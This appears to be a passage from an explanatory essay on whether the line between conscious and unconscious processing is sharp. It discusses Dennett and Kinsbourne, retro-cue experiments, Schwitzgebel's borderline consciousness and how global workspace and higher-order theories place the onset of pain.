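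Dennett and Kinsbourne make this claim only about the few hundred milliseconds during which the brain is still working out what happened. They accept that if someone gave you a false memory on Monday of a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you would not have experienced her on Sunday, however vividly you recalled her.

In some illusions the period is a little longer. In the "cutaneous rabbit", a device taps a person's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. People feel the taps hop up the arm at equal distances, starting from the second tap. If the device taps only the wrist, they feel all five taps there. So where they feel the second tap depends on a tap that comes four intervals, or 200 to 800 milliseconds, later.

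### Multiple drafts and fame in the brain

Dennett and Kinsbourne think the two accounts seem different because people imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. They call this place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that the senses reached the mind through the pineal gland. If such a place existed, it would matter whether the brain changed the spot before or after the spot arrived there.

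Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative is the multiple drafts model. Different parts of the brain detect position, colour and movement at different times, and once one part has detected something, the brain doesn't have to display it again for an inner observer. Interpretations compete and replace one another, and while some disappear without effect, others influence what the person does, remembers and says. Someone questioned at one moment gives one version of events, and may give another if questioned later. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to a paper that circulates by email while its author keeps revising it, so calling any one draft the published version is arbitrary.

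Dennett and Kinsbourne applied their multiple drafts model to the experiment in which people corrected a reach more than 300 milliseconds before they called out that the object had moved. On their account, separate drafts controlled the hand and the voice. In their reply to critics, *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992), they deny that anyone can know whether the call came before, during or after awareness, because "there is nothing to know". They also suspected that the delay was partly due to the task, because adjusting a reach towards a moved object is natural, whereas the required call, "Tah!", has no natural connection to it.

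Dennett later described consciousness as "fame in the brain". On this view, a conscious content has no special property beyond its wide influence in the brain, just as a famous person has none beyond being widely known. Blackmore (2024) explains in *A very special user illusion*, an obituary of Dennett, that for him the broadcasting in global workspace theory only lets a content affect more of what the person says, thinks and does. Many people instead take the theory to mean that broadcasting turns an unconscious content into a conscious one.

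Fame takes time and comes in degrees, so nobody becomes famous at an exact millisecond. Dennett and Kinsbourne make a similar point about Kinsbourne's proposal that a content becomes conscious when it joins the pattern of activity that temporarily dominates the cortex. They ask how long it has to stay there and find no principled answer.

### Cues that come after the stimulus

If it takes time to become conscious of a stimulus, something that happens after it disappears might affect whether a person sees it. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues showed people a single, barely visible striped patch and drew their attention to its location after it had disappeared. This cue made people better at detecting the patch and judging its tilt, and they rated it as more visible. The effect was still robust when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch.

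Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested whether a cue made people see more patches or see the same patches more precisely. Seventeen people looked at the centre of a screen, and a patch appeared for 50 milliseconds inside a circle on the left or right. The cue was a brief dimming of one of the circles, either 100 milliseconds before the patch appeared or 100 or 400 milliseconds after. A mark then showed where the patch had been, and people rotated a second patch to match its tilt.

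The researchers used a mixture model to separate the guesses from the other answers. Without a cue, people guessed on about 45% of trials. They guessed less often when the cue was on the same side as the patch than when it was on the other side. This reduction shrank from 2.03 standard deviations for the early cue to 1.23 for the cue at 100 milliseconds and 0.42 for the cue at 400 milliseconds. The side of the cue had no significant effect on precision. Thibault and colleagues concluded that the late cue brought patches to consciousness that people would otherwise have missed.

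One problem with this conclusion is that Thibault and colleagues compared four models, but not the continuous model of Cohen and colleagues. When people perform poorly, as they did here, that model also predicts fewer apparent guesses and little change in precision. The late cue may therefore have strengthened a weak impression on many trials instead of creating an experience on a few.

Second, the Orwellian account also fits the results. Thibault and colleagues assume that people who cannot report a single patch less than a second later never consciously saw it. They argue that if the cue merely protected a memory, it should have made answers more precise. But people might forget a faint patch completely, just as they forget the disc in masking on the Orwellian account. A cue that prevented this would reduce guesses without changing precision. Dennett and Kinsbourne would say that "the cue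 caused the experience" and "the cue saved the memory of it" describe the same events.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Garnier-Allain and colleagues, in *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words*, played a different stream of sound to each ear and found that a later cue could help people recover a spoken word they had initially missed. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, found that people relied more on late cues as the target became harder to see. They take this as evidence that perception and memory are continuous, a view close to Dennett and Kinsbourne's.

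### Seeing a word but not its letters

*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) used a spoken word as the cue. A written French word appeared for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that masked it. About a quarter of a second after it appeared, people heard a word that was either related to it, such as "porcupine" after "hedgehog", or unrelated, such as "automaton". The first three experiments included 51 people.

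After a related cue, people were better at naming the written word, even when the researchers corrected for guesses based on the cue. They were also slightly better at telling whether a word had appeared. But they were no better at reporting whether it was in capitals or, in the second experiment, whether it was above or below the centre. Rimsky Robert and colleagues conclude that the cue made people conscious of the word's meaning after the mask had disrupted the brain's record of how it looked.

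The simplest alternative is that people saw a few letters, such as "edg", and used "porcupine" to work out the rest. But people who had seen letters should usually have known whether they were capitals. In the first experiment, when people named the word correctly, they were right about capitals 92.9% of the time after an unrelated cue and 86.3% after a related one. In four further experiments with 72 people, the cue was the written word itself, spoken. Hearing it beforehand helped people judge whether the written word was in capitals, but hearing it afterwards did not. In both cases, they could have combined what they heard with glimpsed letters.

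The 86.3% figure is too high for people to have been almost clueless about how these words looked, as Rimsky Robert and colleagues describe them. It probably averages two kinds of trial. If people had to guess about capitals for every extra word that the cue helped them name, those extra words would make up only about 15% of the words they got right. So the effect seems to be real but fairly rare. People also gave their ratings after hearing the cue, and a spoken word that matches a faint trace might make them more confident that they had seen something without making them see it.

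### Letters that people see but cannot name

George Sperling had already used late cues in 1960. He briefly showed people an array of letters, and they could name only three or four. But if a cue picked out one row up to a second later, they named more of that row's letters than they could without a cue. They did not know in advance which row they would have to report, so information about all the rows must have outlasted the display.

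People in such experiments often feel that they saw every letter. Block accepts this impression and argues that they experience the whole array but have access to only part of it. If so, people are phenomenally conscious of more than they can report. Amir and colleagues also argued this about the hiss that people noticed only when it stopped. According to *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, researchers originally thought that late cues moved items from a large, short-lived sensory memory into a smaller, more stable one without affecting perception.

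Sergent's experiments suggest another explanation. If a late cue can make people conscious of a patch they would have missed, it might do the same for a row of letters. People would then have unconscious information about the whole array and become conscious of whichever row the cue picked out. Thibault and colleagues say only that this explanation cannot be ruled out. Their patch was barely visible and appeared alone, whereas Sperling's letters were easy to see but too numerous to remember. The explanation also has to account for people's sense that they saw all the letters before the cue arrived.

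Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss a similar case without a cue. A person sees several letters at once, can say how many there were and feels that all were distinct, but can name only some. They ask whether the person failed to perceive the others or perceived them and quickly forgot. They think this question needs an answer only if there is an inner theatre that each letter either entered or did not.

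They also challenge Block to explain how anyone could find out which brain activity is phenomenally conscious. People's reports fit both the Orwellian and the Stalinesque accounts. People who watched their own brains in a scanner would still have to rely on their judgement about what they were experiencing, and Block denies that experience is just a matter of judgement. Block can reply that an experience may exist even if nobody can find out about it.

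### Not knowing and there being no fact

The same reply applies to Blackmore, since there may be a fact about whether she was conscious of her watch even if she does not know it. A tree had a definite number of leaves last Tuesday, though nobody knows the number. Several philosophers accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the view that a question has no meaning if no test could answer it.

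Blackmore answers that more information would not help. With a complete record of her brain on the hill, scientists could follow the climbing and the glance in every detail, but she thinks they would find nothing further that made one conscious and the other not. A photograph, by contrast, could have supplied the missing leaf count.

Dennett and Kinsbourne answer by comparing consciousness to the British Empire. Britain and the United States signed a peace treaty on 24 December 1814, but British troops who had not heard of it fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later. Historians might find out when each official heard the news, but not the exact moment when the Empire learned of the treaty, because there was no such moment. Consciousness is real, as the Empire was, but there is likewise no exact moment when a person becomes conscious of something.

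The comparison works only if nothing in the brain marks the start of consciousness, but ignition might. Dennett and Kinsbourne consider such a sharp change and ask why it, rather than some earlier or later event, should count as the start. A supporter of ignition can point to clear cases, in which people report what ignites and miss what doesn't. But in these cases people also remember the content and act on it, so the cases cannot show which of these properties matters. This is a good argument against choosing a boundary from reports alone, but a weaker one against a theory that explains other facts about consciousness and needs the boundary to do so.

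Blackmore also needs more than Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument about timing. She had glanced at her watch two steps earlier, and the driver's journey lasted several minutes, so the brain could have finished interpreting either event long before anyone asked about it. Even if the argument is right, there may have been a fact about whether the glance and the drive were conscious.

### What a memory is evidence of

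Blackmore's memory of her watch may be evidence that she was conscious of it. She could recall how her arm looked in the sunlight, and the simplest explanation is that she had seen it consciously. A missing memory is weaker evidence that someone was not conscious of something. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite Herbert Jasper, who argued from epileptic seizures and the drug scopolamine that the brain mechanisms of awareness can work without those that let people recall it. Some drivers may also have been conscious of the road but be unable to recall it for ordinary reasons, such as having had no reason to remember it.

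Blackmore would say that the memory shows only that her brain had registered the watch and that she was conscious of remembering it when she asked. If Sergent and colleagues are right, the brain can keep information that was unconscious when it arrived, and a later cue can make it conscious. The question on the hill could have worked like such a cue. But that would mean the glance was unconscious until she asked, a definite answer that Blackmore does not believe.

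Dennett could say that the glance had a little fame at the time, since she learned from it that she was on schedule, and more once she had asked about it. The driver's view of the road guided the steering but had little effect on later thought. For Dennett, there is nothing more to find out about whether either was "really" conscious. This answer fits his view better than Blackmore's, because it allows some contents to be more conscious than others before anyone asks.

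### What an attribution is about

If people attribute consciousness to a glance, something about the glance should make the attribution true or false, just as attributing a painting to Vermeer is correct only if he painted it.

Dennett can accept this. On his view, a claim to have been conscious of something is true when the content had enough of the right effects, though no exact amount counts as enough. Dennett and Kinsbourne call themselves realists about consciousness and regard a later report as normally sufficient evidence of an experience. They hold that only some questions about experience lack answers.

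Blackmore's position is harder to defend, because she holds that nothing about the processes themselves makes them conscious. She could say that the question creates a relation between a process and a temporary model of the self, and that calling the process conscious describes this relation. But then there is a definite difference between processes that have this relation and those that do not. A higher-order theorist, who holds that people are conscious only of what they represent themselves as perceiving, could call the first group conscious. The glance would have been unconscious on the hill and become conscious when she asked, and so would the breathing.

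Blackmore could reply that this only renames what happens when people ask, and does not show that anything was missing from the earlier glance. But she also holds that asking makes people conscious in a way they were not before, and many of her students described it as waking up. If the question changes their experience, they must have had either some experience or none before it.

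## Whether the cases show that the divide is not sharp

It seems obvious that a person must have had either some experience or none. People who doubt this usually start from awkward cases. For each of the six cases, the table gives the claim it best supports and the best reply available to someone who believes in a sharp divide.

| Case | Claim it supports best | Best reply for a sharp divide |
|---|---|---|
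| Correcting a reach | Criteria conflict: people correct a deviation and deny it, but are less confident in the denial | The goal is conscious and the correction is not, and unconscious information can lower confidence |
| Expert typing | Criteria conflict: typists delete a letter and deny having made an error | Two systems monitor typing, and only one of them is conscious |
| Speaking | Only results are conscious: speakers know their words but not how they found them | This puts every process on the unconscious side of a sharp line |
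| Things outside attention | Consciousness is graded: some people feel a foot only as part of a vague bodily sense | Attention comes in degrees, and people differ in what they count as feeling a foot |
| Faint stimuli and blindsight | Consciousness is graded: visibility ratings and accuracy rise together | A person can be fully conscious of something faint |
| What one was conscious of a moment ago | People attribute consciousness when asked: the glance at the watch seemed conscious only after the question | There was a fact at the time, and memory is poor evidence of it |

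The middle column leaves out indeterminacy because no experiment of this kind could show it directly. Someone whose experience was neither definitely present nor definitely absent might hesitate, choose a middle rating or change their answer when the wording changed. But someone who had a definite experience and found it hard to judge might do the same.

### From conflicting evidence to no fact

The argument from the cases to a blurred divide goes roughly like this:

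1. Some states meet some criteria for consciousness and fail others.
2. Better measurement does not tell us which criterion to trust.
3. So there is no fact about whether these states are conscious.
4. If there is no fact about some states, the divide is not sharp.

The cases support step 1 well, and the long dispute over blindsight supports step 2. Step 4 follows from what a sharp divide means. Step 3 is the weakest because it moves from what people can find out to what there is. Critics said Dennett and Kinsbourne made the same move.

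Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and zombies*, objects to the same move in discussions of falling asleep and of sounds that fade until listeners are unsure they heard anything. Such examples are equally compatible with an exact cut-off that nobody knows, though they tempt people to think that there is no fact of the matter in borderline cases. To support step 3, a critic of the sharp divide needs some reason to think that nothing in the brain marks an exact cut-off.

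### Day, night and twilight

Even if step 3 is right, conscious and unconscious processing may still be different, just as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night. The sharp-divide view claims both that every state falls on one side or the other and that the two sides really differ, and the second claim can be true without the first.

Most critics of a sharp line accept this. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues that there are in-between cases but uses clear ones to explain what "conscious" means. Its example of a conscious process is the pain of a pinch, and its unconscious examples are the adjustments that keep a person balanced while walking and the knowledge that Obama was president in 2010 when the person isn't thinking about it. Of the five ways of denying a sharp divide, only Blackmore's attribution claim challenges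 the difference itself, because she holds that nothing about a process makes it conscious before someone asks.

Borderline cases cause a problem for the contrast method, which compares conscious with unconscious processing. The obvious way to learn how the two differ is to compare clear cases of each. Researchers who flash a word so briefly that people see it half the time are doing something closer to comparing borderline cases. If some trials are in between, sorting them all into "seen" and "unseen" puts similar trials in both groups and makes the measured difference too small.

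Researchers can always draw a line by convention. Astronomers say that civil twilight ends when the centre of the sun is six degrees below the horizon, a boundary they chose rather than discovered. Researchers could use the subjective threshold in the same way.

### More content or more consciousness

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen object that people often mistake degrees of something else for degrees of consciousness. They wrote in 2016 about patients with severe brain injuries, whom doctors commonly rank by level of consciousness. Hohwy says in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) that "You're always either conscious or not conscious", and that what varies is how much a person is conscious of and what they do with it. On this view, doctors should ask whether a patient hears familiar voices at the bedside or only meaningless noise, rather than how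 conscious the patient is.

Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, separates these questions by distinguishing two things people may mean when they say, as they often do, that a conscious creature has "the lights on inside". They may mean the light, which is whatever makes the creature feel any way at all, or the lit room, which is what it feels like to be that creature. Making the creature's experience richer doesn't increase whatever makes it feel any way at all.

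Much of the evidence for degrees of consciousness may be about what people are conscious of, not how conscious they are of it. Someone who sees a B and an A but not the word "bat" may be fully conscious of two letters. Schwitzgebel agrees that vague content is not enough for borderline consciousness. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, and still definitely be picturing a hen. A tone fading into silence is a harder example. In 1996 the philosopher Michael Tye suggested that it might produce a borderline experience, but by 2021 he thought that the listener is consciously hearing throughout, and hears silence at the end.

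This reply works best when a person is clearly conscious of something and the only question is what. It works less well for the steady hiss that people denied hearing and then noticed when it stopped, because the question there was whether they had heard it at all. Hohwy's remark is also about whole people, while the doubt in all six cases was about a single mental state. The people in those cases were awake and therefore conscious, but it doesn't follow that each of their mental states was definitely conscious or definitely not. So Bayne, Hohwy and Owen give a good reason not to infer degrees of consciousness from degrees of content, clarity or attention, but their distinction does not show that consciousness has no degrees.

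### One word with several meanings

The criteria may conflict only because "conscious" means several things. When a typist deletes a letter and then denies having made an error, information about the error was available for controlling the fingers but not for report. Both are definite facts. Asking whether the typist was "really" conscious of the error may only be asking which sense of the word to use.

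The philosopher David Papineau thinks the word "conscious" has this kind of ambiguity. It could refer to a certain kind of brain state or to the function that state performs, and because the two normally occur together, people have never had to choose. Schwitzgebel quotes Papineau's comparison, taken from Block, with a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. If the word meant a substance that came from whales, it did not apply to the new product, but if it meant anything with that appearance and use, it did. Probably nothing in the way people had used the word settled which meaning was right.

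If Papineau is right, some questions about consciousness have no answer, but each of the things the word "consciousness" might refer to could still have a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is so ambiguous, because pains, sights and thoughts share an obvious property and the word refers to that property. He adds that even if the word were ambiguous, this would not make the divide sharp, since each candidate probably has borderline cases of its own. Access seems to be an example, because whether the blindsight patient GY reported something depended partly on how the experimenter put the question.

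### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel does not rely on conflicting reports. His argument is about what consciousness depends on, and it offers the support that step 3 needs. He calls a property vague if it has borderline cases, as baldness and greenness do. Being exactly equal to four is not vague. To find out which kind of property consciousness is, he asks which things have it, from electrons and sponges to dogs and people. There are four possible answers:

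- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious.
- Some things are conscious and the rest are not, with a sudden line between them.
- Some things are conscious and some are not, with borderline cases in between.

Most people find the two extreme answers absurd, and Schwitzgebel argues that accepting either one still leaves the choice between the other two. Someone who thinks that every electron is conscious must still decide which combinations of particles are conscious, unless they accept that every scattered group of particles in the universe is a conscious subject. Someone who thinks that nothing is conscious usually means that nothing has the immaterial property they associate with the word. They will still want a term for whatever separates a felt pain from the body's adjustments to keep its balance, and can then ask whether that has a sharp boundary.

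The argument against a sharp line is that, on most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information. A creature or state is conscious if it has enough of this, and "enough" is likely to be vague, as it is for hair and baldness. Something that comes in degrees can still have an exact cutoff, as age does for voting, but the law sets that cutoff. Something else would have to set it in the brain, and Schwitzgebel considers two possibilities.

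One view is that consciousness begins suddenly, as ice does when water freezes. But freezing changes many properties together, including hardness and the ability to bear weight. If consciousness were like this, memory, attention, planning and brain activity should all change at once whenever someone falls asleep, starts to dream or comes out of anaesthesia. Schwitzgebel reports that they do not always do so. A defender of the view could answer that experience begins abruptly while everything else changes slowly. In that case, experience would hardly affect what people do, and it would not reliably match the behaviour and brain activity that researchers use as evidence for it.

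The sharp-divide view needs every transition to be perfectly abrupt, while Schwitzgebel accepts only that abrupt transitions may be typical. Ignition is the best candidate for a sudden change, but the simple feedback rule that illustrates it does not make every transition perfectly abrupt. Activity that starts below 5 dies out, but a flash that starts the loop at 4.99 is still at 4.6 after four trips and needs three more to fall below 1. Starting points so close to 5 would be rare, but from them activity stays near 5 for several trips. A defender of the sharp divide can place the start of consciousness at some exact level on the way up, but the rule gives no reason to prefer one level to another.

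The other possibility is that consciousness begins with the smallest possible amount, as having money begins with one cent. In 2006 Schwitzgebel thought that being conscious was more like having money than like being red, but he now asks what a cent's worth of experience would be. Perhaps a person's visual field could shrink to one grey dot and then vanish. But people waking from dreamless sleep do not seem to pass through anything so simple, and a brain doing many complicated things at once is unlikely to produce exactly one speck of experience.

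The argument assumes that consciousness arises from natural processes of the kind scientists study, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that someone certain that there are no borderline cases could reject this assumption instead. The argument also supports only the conclusion that borderline cases probably exist somewhere. Schwitzgebel's candidates include the feeling of one's shoes or a background hum outside attention, and faint images, such as those shown briefly before a mask. People usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds, usually miss one shown for 30, and are often unsure in between. He does not commit to any of these candidates, so the argument makes indeterminacy a serious explanation of the six cases without showing that it is the right one for any of them.

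### Trying to imagine a half-present experience

Many philosophers reject borderline consciousness because they cannot imagine it. As a person passes from dreamless sleep into a dream, there seems to be at each moment either some experience, however hazy, or none. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Tye, compares hazy experience to the light of a dim lamp, which is still definitely light.

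Schwitzgebel felt the same in 2006. He thought the gradual development of brains gave excellent reason to expect in-between states, but he could not make sense of one. He reasoned that if people feel their feet in their shoes at all, however vaguely, they really do feel them. He wondered whether the problem was his own imagination.

By 2023 Schwitzgebel had decided that the problem lay in using imagination to look for borderline states. Imagining what a state is like means imagining that it is definitely like something, and a borderline state is not. He compares this to looking for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald, which would reveal no borderline cases even if they existed. He concedes that this leaves him little to say about borderline states except that they lie between clearly conscious and clearly unconscious ones. A good theory would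 help, because if scientists knew that consciousness depended on the size of a workspace in the brain, and knew one size that was certainly large enough and another that was certainly too small, they could study the sizes in between.

Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, argues that the difficulty shows more than this, namely that the concept of a conscious state is sharp. People who understand a vague concept can line up cases by some feature that gradually changes, such as the amount of hair for "bald". Antony thinks "conscious state" has no such feature. Having a point of view doesn't qualify, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of active neurons doesn't qualify either, because a person can understand the word "conscious" without believing that consciousness depends on neurons.

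Simon thinks that this argument needs repair. On a loose reading, Antony's requirement is too easy to meet, and on a strict reading, as the philosopher Berit Brogaard has argued, even "bald" would fail it. Simon proposes instead that for every borderline case, some description must show any competent speaker why it is borderline. "Orange" meets this requirement, because a borderline shade can be described as halfway between orange and red. No physical description would work for "conscious", because a competent speaker could always suppose that it describes what philosophers call a zombie, a being physically just like a person but with no experience. A zombie is clearly unconscious, so the description wouldn't show that the case is borderline. Descriptions of experience, such as "drifting off to sleep", also fail, because they don't rule out an exact cut-off.

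Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments show at most a limit in our concepts. In 1500, people used the words "gold" and "alive" well enough, but they might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that everything is either alive or not. The truth is closer to the reverse. Antony grants that our concept of consciousness might one day become vague, as the concept of life did, and Simon grants that describing a borderline case might need vocabulary that nobody has invented yet. These concessions weaken the objection considerably, because if people may lack the words for borderline consciousness, their failure to describe it is poor evidence that it does not exist.

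Simon's conclusion is also limited to whole creatures. Everyone in the six cases was plainly conscious, so the conclusion would apply to those cases only if it extended to single states. It rules out vagueness, but not every other reason there might be no fact about whether something is conscious. Antony and Simon both acknowledge that if consciousness is not vague, the leading theories can be at most approximately right, because they define it in vague terms.

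### What degrees of consciousness would be

A person can reject borderline cases and still accept that experience comes in degrees. Simon, for example, allows that experience can be more or less intense, as long as there is always a definite answer about whether it is present.

Some philosophers doubt that even this makes sense, because they think "more conscious than" has no meaning when "conscious" refers to having experience. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that the phrase is meaningful and that people who ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others are asking a real question.

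We can understand the phrase without knowing which differences it describes. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) therefore asks what a graded property must be like for its degrees to count as degrees of consciousness. Many properties in the six cases come in degrees, but most are poor candidates. A person in a crowded market sees more than a person in an empty field, but isn't more conscious for that reason alone. Sensitivity (d′) varies smoothly, but even a smoke alarm, which isn't conscious, has some. Attention may be only a precondition for consciousness.

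A better candidate would be a property that makes states conscious and that conscious states can have more or less of. For example, if being conscious consisted in influencing many other brain systems, a state with more influence could be more conscious. Lee rejects the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness and concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Lee argues that on most theories it does. Visibility ratings are therefore limited evidence without a theory, because a smoothly rising rating supports degrees of consciousness only if it follows whatever makes the state conscious, and not merely the clarity of the word on the screen.

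### Moving the line instead of blurring it

The claim that people are conscious only of results still draws a sharp line, but in a different place. The psychologist Nick Chater defends a version of it in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden depths of unconscious belief and motive. On his account, the brain interprets what the senses supply, one problem at a time, and conscious experience is "merely the output of this remarkable process" (quoted in Blackmore and Troscianko, *Out With Folk Psychology, In With What?*, 2019).

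White holds that information can be conscious but the operations on it never are. On this view, people working out 17 times 6 or finding a word may notice results along the way, but never the operations that produced them. Both tasks therefore involve a divide between information and operations. This differs from the common assumption that arithmetic is a conscious kind of thinking and word-finding an unconscious kind.

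Moving the line in this way easily explains much of the evidence from reaching, typing and speaking, where the things people could not describe were mostly operations. It does little to explain the other cases, because a shoe's pressure, a masked word and the time on a watch are all information, and White does not think that all information is conscious. Parts of the visual cortex respond to colour about 60 milliseconds after a coloured object appears, but people become conscious of the colour only after about 150 to 200 milliseconds. On White's account, an object's redness is information encoded in neural activity at both times, and nobody understands what changes when it becomes conscious. So there must also be a difference between conscious and unconscious information, and the experiments with faint stimuli raise doubts about whether that difference is sharp.

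The line between information and operations may also be less clear in a brain than in a diagram. White identifies information about redness with the firing rates of certain neurons, but firing is something neurons do, so whether it counts as information or as part of the processing may depend on which step a researcher is trying to explain.

Blackmore and Troscianko object that Chater never questions the assumption that every thought and brain process must be either conscious or unconscious. They also think he struggles to explain how people walk while thinking about something else. He says walking is too automatic to count as interpretation, but they find this circular, because the only reason it doesn't count seems to be that the person is not attending to it.

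While walking on a moorland path, Blackmore tested Chater's claim that people have one thought at a time by counting her steps while wondering whether two thoughts at once were possible. She then noticed that the tune of "The Holly and the Ivy" seemed to have been running in her head for a while, perhaps since she passed a holly tree some minutes earlier. She expects Chater to say that she invented this history when she noticed the tune. Her report cannot rule this out, a weakness it shares with any memory of what one was conscious of a moment ago.

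Oakley and Halligan (2017), in *Chasing the Rainbow*, propose to stop dividing psychological processes into conscious and unconscious, because they think all of them are non-conscious. In their account, brain systems produce a person's thoughts, intentions, perceptions and sense of self, and combine some of these into a continuous "personal narrative" that the person can remember and share. Experience accompanies this narrative without influencing it, as a rainbow accompanies sunlit rain without affecting the rain. White more cautiously claims that people wrongly credit experience with the functions of information, without saying that experience has no function.

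Part of Oakley and Halligan's evidence comes from studies of voluntary movement. Brain activity that prepares a movement begins before people report intending to move. The same kind of activity precedes movements made under hypnotic suggestion, which people don't feel they intended. So the brain can prepare a movement without a felt intention, but as Block argued about speech, something can be unnecessary for a task and still contribute to it. Their comparison of experience to a rainbow is also awkward, because rainbows do affect people, who point at them and photograph them, even though they don't affect the rain. People also talk about their experiences, and if experience had no influence on anything, it would have no influence on what they say about it.

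Oakley and Halligan's proposal also leaves a divide between what the personal narrative includes and what it leaves out, because they hold that awareness accompanies only the narrative. We can still ask whether Blackmore's narrative included the glance at her watch before she questioned herself, and whether a narrative can partly include something.

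## What follows for theories of consciousness

Most theories of consciousness draw the line between conscious and unconscious processing at a particular event or property in the brain. How a blurred line would affect a theory depends on where the theory draws it and why.

### A tack in the foot

Brian Tomasik, who writes on ethics for the website Reducing Suffering, uses a small accident to compare the theories. A person drops a tack while hanging a map and steps on it three days later. Tomasik lists 24 events, beginning when the person realises they don't know where Eritrea is. The table includes only the events after the injury.

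| What happens | View that starts conscious pain here |
|---|---|
| The tack damages the skin, and nerve endings in the foot fire | None of the main theories |
| The signal passes from neuron to neuron up to the brain | None of the main theories |
| Sensory areas turn the signals into an assessment of damage | Recurrent processing theory |
| The assessment spreads through much of the brain | Global workspace theory |
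| The brain links the assessment to its representations of the person and the foot, and the person realises that their foot hurts | Higher-order theories |
| The person shouts "Ouch, my foot!" | The view that experience requires speech |
| Meanwhile, the brain stores a memory, learns to avoid what led to the injury and plans how to get the tack out | None of the main theories |
| The person removes the tack and decides never to use tacks again | An economist's view that only choices reveal pain |

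Tomasik places recurrent processing theory, which ties experience to feedback between brain areas, close to the step where the signal spreads. It comes a step earlier in the table here because Victor Lamme's version requires feedback only within the sensory areas. Integrated information theory has no row because it identifies an experience with the causal structure of a whole system, not with a step in a sequence. Dennett's view has no row because he thinks that experience doesn't start at any particular step.

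Some of these starting points are plainly conventions. Shouting does not change the pain, and someone who bites their lip to avoid waking a baby hurts just as much. Tomasik thinks the earlier points are conventions too. If spreading the signal through the whole brain makes the pain conscious, he sees no reason why spreading it through part of the brain would not make it somewhat conscious. The same argument can apply to simpler processes. A spinal reflex passes on information without involving the brain, and even a single neuron combines its inputs and affects other neurons by firing or staying silent. Tomasik finds no point at which the nervous system starts doing something of a different kind.

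But ordinary mechanisms can produce sharp breaks. A neuron, for example, adds up inputs that vary smoothly and then either fires or does not. So although the steps are similar, something may still change abruptly when the damage signal spreads.

The choice between the theories hardly matters in an ordinary accident, because a healthy adult goes through all the steps. It matters when some steps happen without the others. Tomasik imagines a loud bang that takes the person's attention just as the tack goes in. On global workspace theory, the pain is not conscious until its signal wins the competition with the bang. On Lamme's theory, the foot may already hurt, although the person could not say so.

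### Two ways to understand the workspace

*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by proponents of five theories, most of whom had taken part in a public debate in 2022. Dehaene, representing global workspace theory, describes consciousness as a property of a certain kind of information processing. He compares ignition to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

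On this account, the brain can hold information about the tack unconsciously for several reasons. The information may exist only in the strength of connections between neurons, or there may be no specialised group of neurons that represents it explicitly. The neurons that carry it may have no link to the workspace, or their activity may be too brief and weak. Or attention may be on something else, such as the bang.

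Dehaene's evidence includes an experiment by Pieter Roelfsema's team, who showed monkeys a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported a dot. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, ignited whenever the monkeys reported one, even when there was no dot. This fits Dehaene's theory if the monkeys thought they saw a dot on the trials without one. But they may have only guessed, so the ignition might accompany the decision to report a dot rather than the experience of seeing one.

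As Blackmore points out, many people think broadcasting makes an unconscious content conscious, while Dennett thought it only gives the content more influence. He thought theorists should always ask what a content causes after it has supposedly entered consciousness. After the damage signal spreads, the person can shout, remember and plan. On the popular reading, these are effects of a pain that the broadcast made conscious, whereas Dennett thought that feeling the pain consists in effects like these.

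This difference affects whether we should expect a sharp divide. If broadcasting changes the status of a content, there should be a fact about whether each content has changed. If feeling pain consists in many effects, a signal can have some of them and not others, as when a typist deletes a wrong letter and cannot report having done so. Dehaene combines parts of both readings. Much like Dennett, he identifies consciousness with the availability of information, but he holds that this availability arises suddenly.

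White agrees with Dennett that the broadcast produces all the effects credited to consciousness, but denies that this explains experience. Baars wrote, for example, that being conscious of an event seems to help people store a memory of it. White replies that storage depends on whether the memory system can access the information. Such information may also tend to be conscious, but this would be incidental. White thinks that nobody has yet proposed a mechanism that generates experience. If that is right, even a perfectly abrupt ignition would show only that information becomes available abruptly, and would leave open whether experience begins abruptly too.

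### Representing oneself as being in pain

Higher-order theorists hold that experience requires more than perception. In the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming's example, a brain that represents a red apple can guide the hand to it unconsciously, but the person consciously sees the apple only if the brain also represents, in some way, that it is in that perceptual state. Unlike Dehaene, Fleming allows that a brain could broadcast the perception widely without the person being conscious of it.

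Theorists disagree about how much the higher-order representation contains. On "rich" versions, it repeats the perception's content in full and determines the experience, even if it misrepresents the perception. On "sparse" versions, the perception supplies the content and the higher-order state only tracks how precise, intense or reliable the perception is. In Fleming's sparse model, one layer of the brain's processing identifies the stimulus, and a layer above it estimates whether the signal reflects something real or just noise.

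A sparse theory can easily allow degrees of consciousness because reliability comes in degrees. A rich theory has less room for them if a person either represents themselves as being in pain or does not. But this representation may also have borderline cases, since a brain can link a damage signal more or less fully to the foot and to the person whose foot it is.

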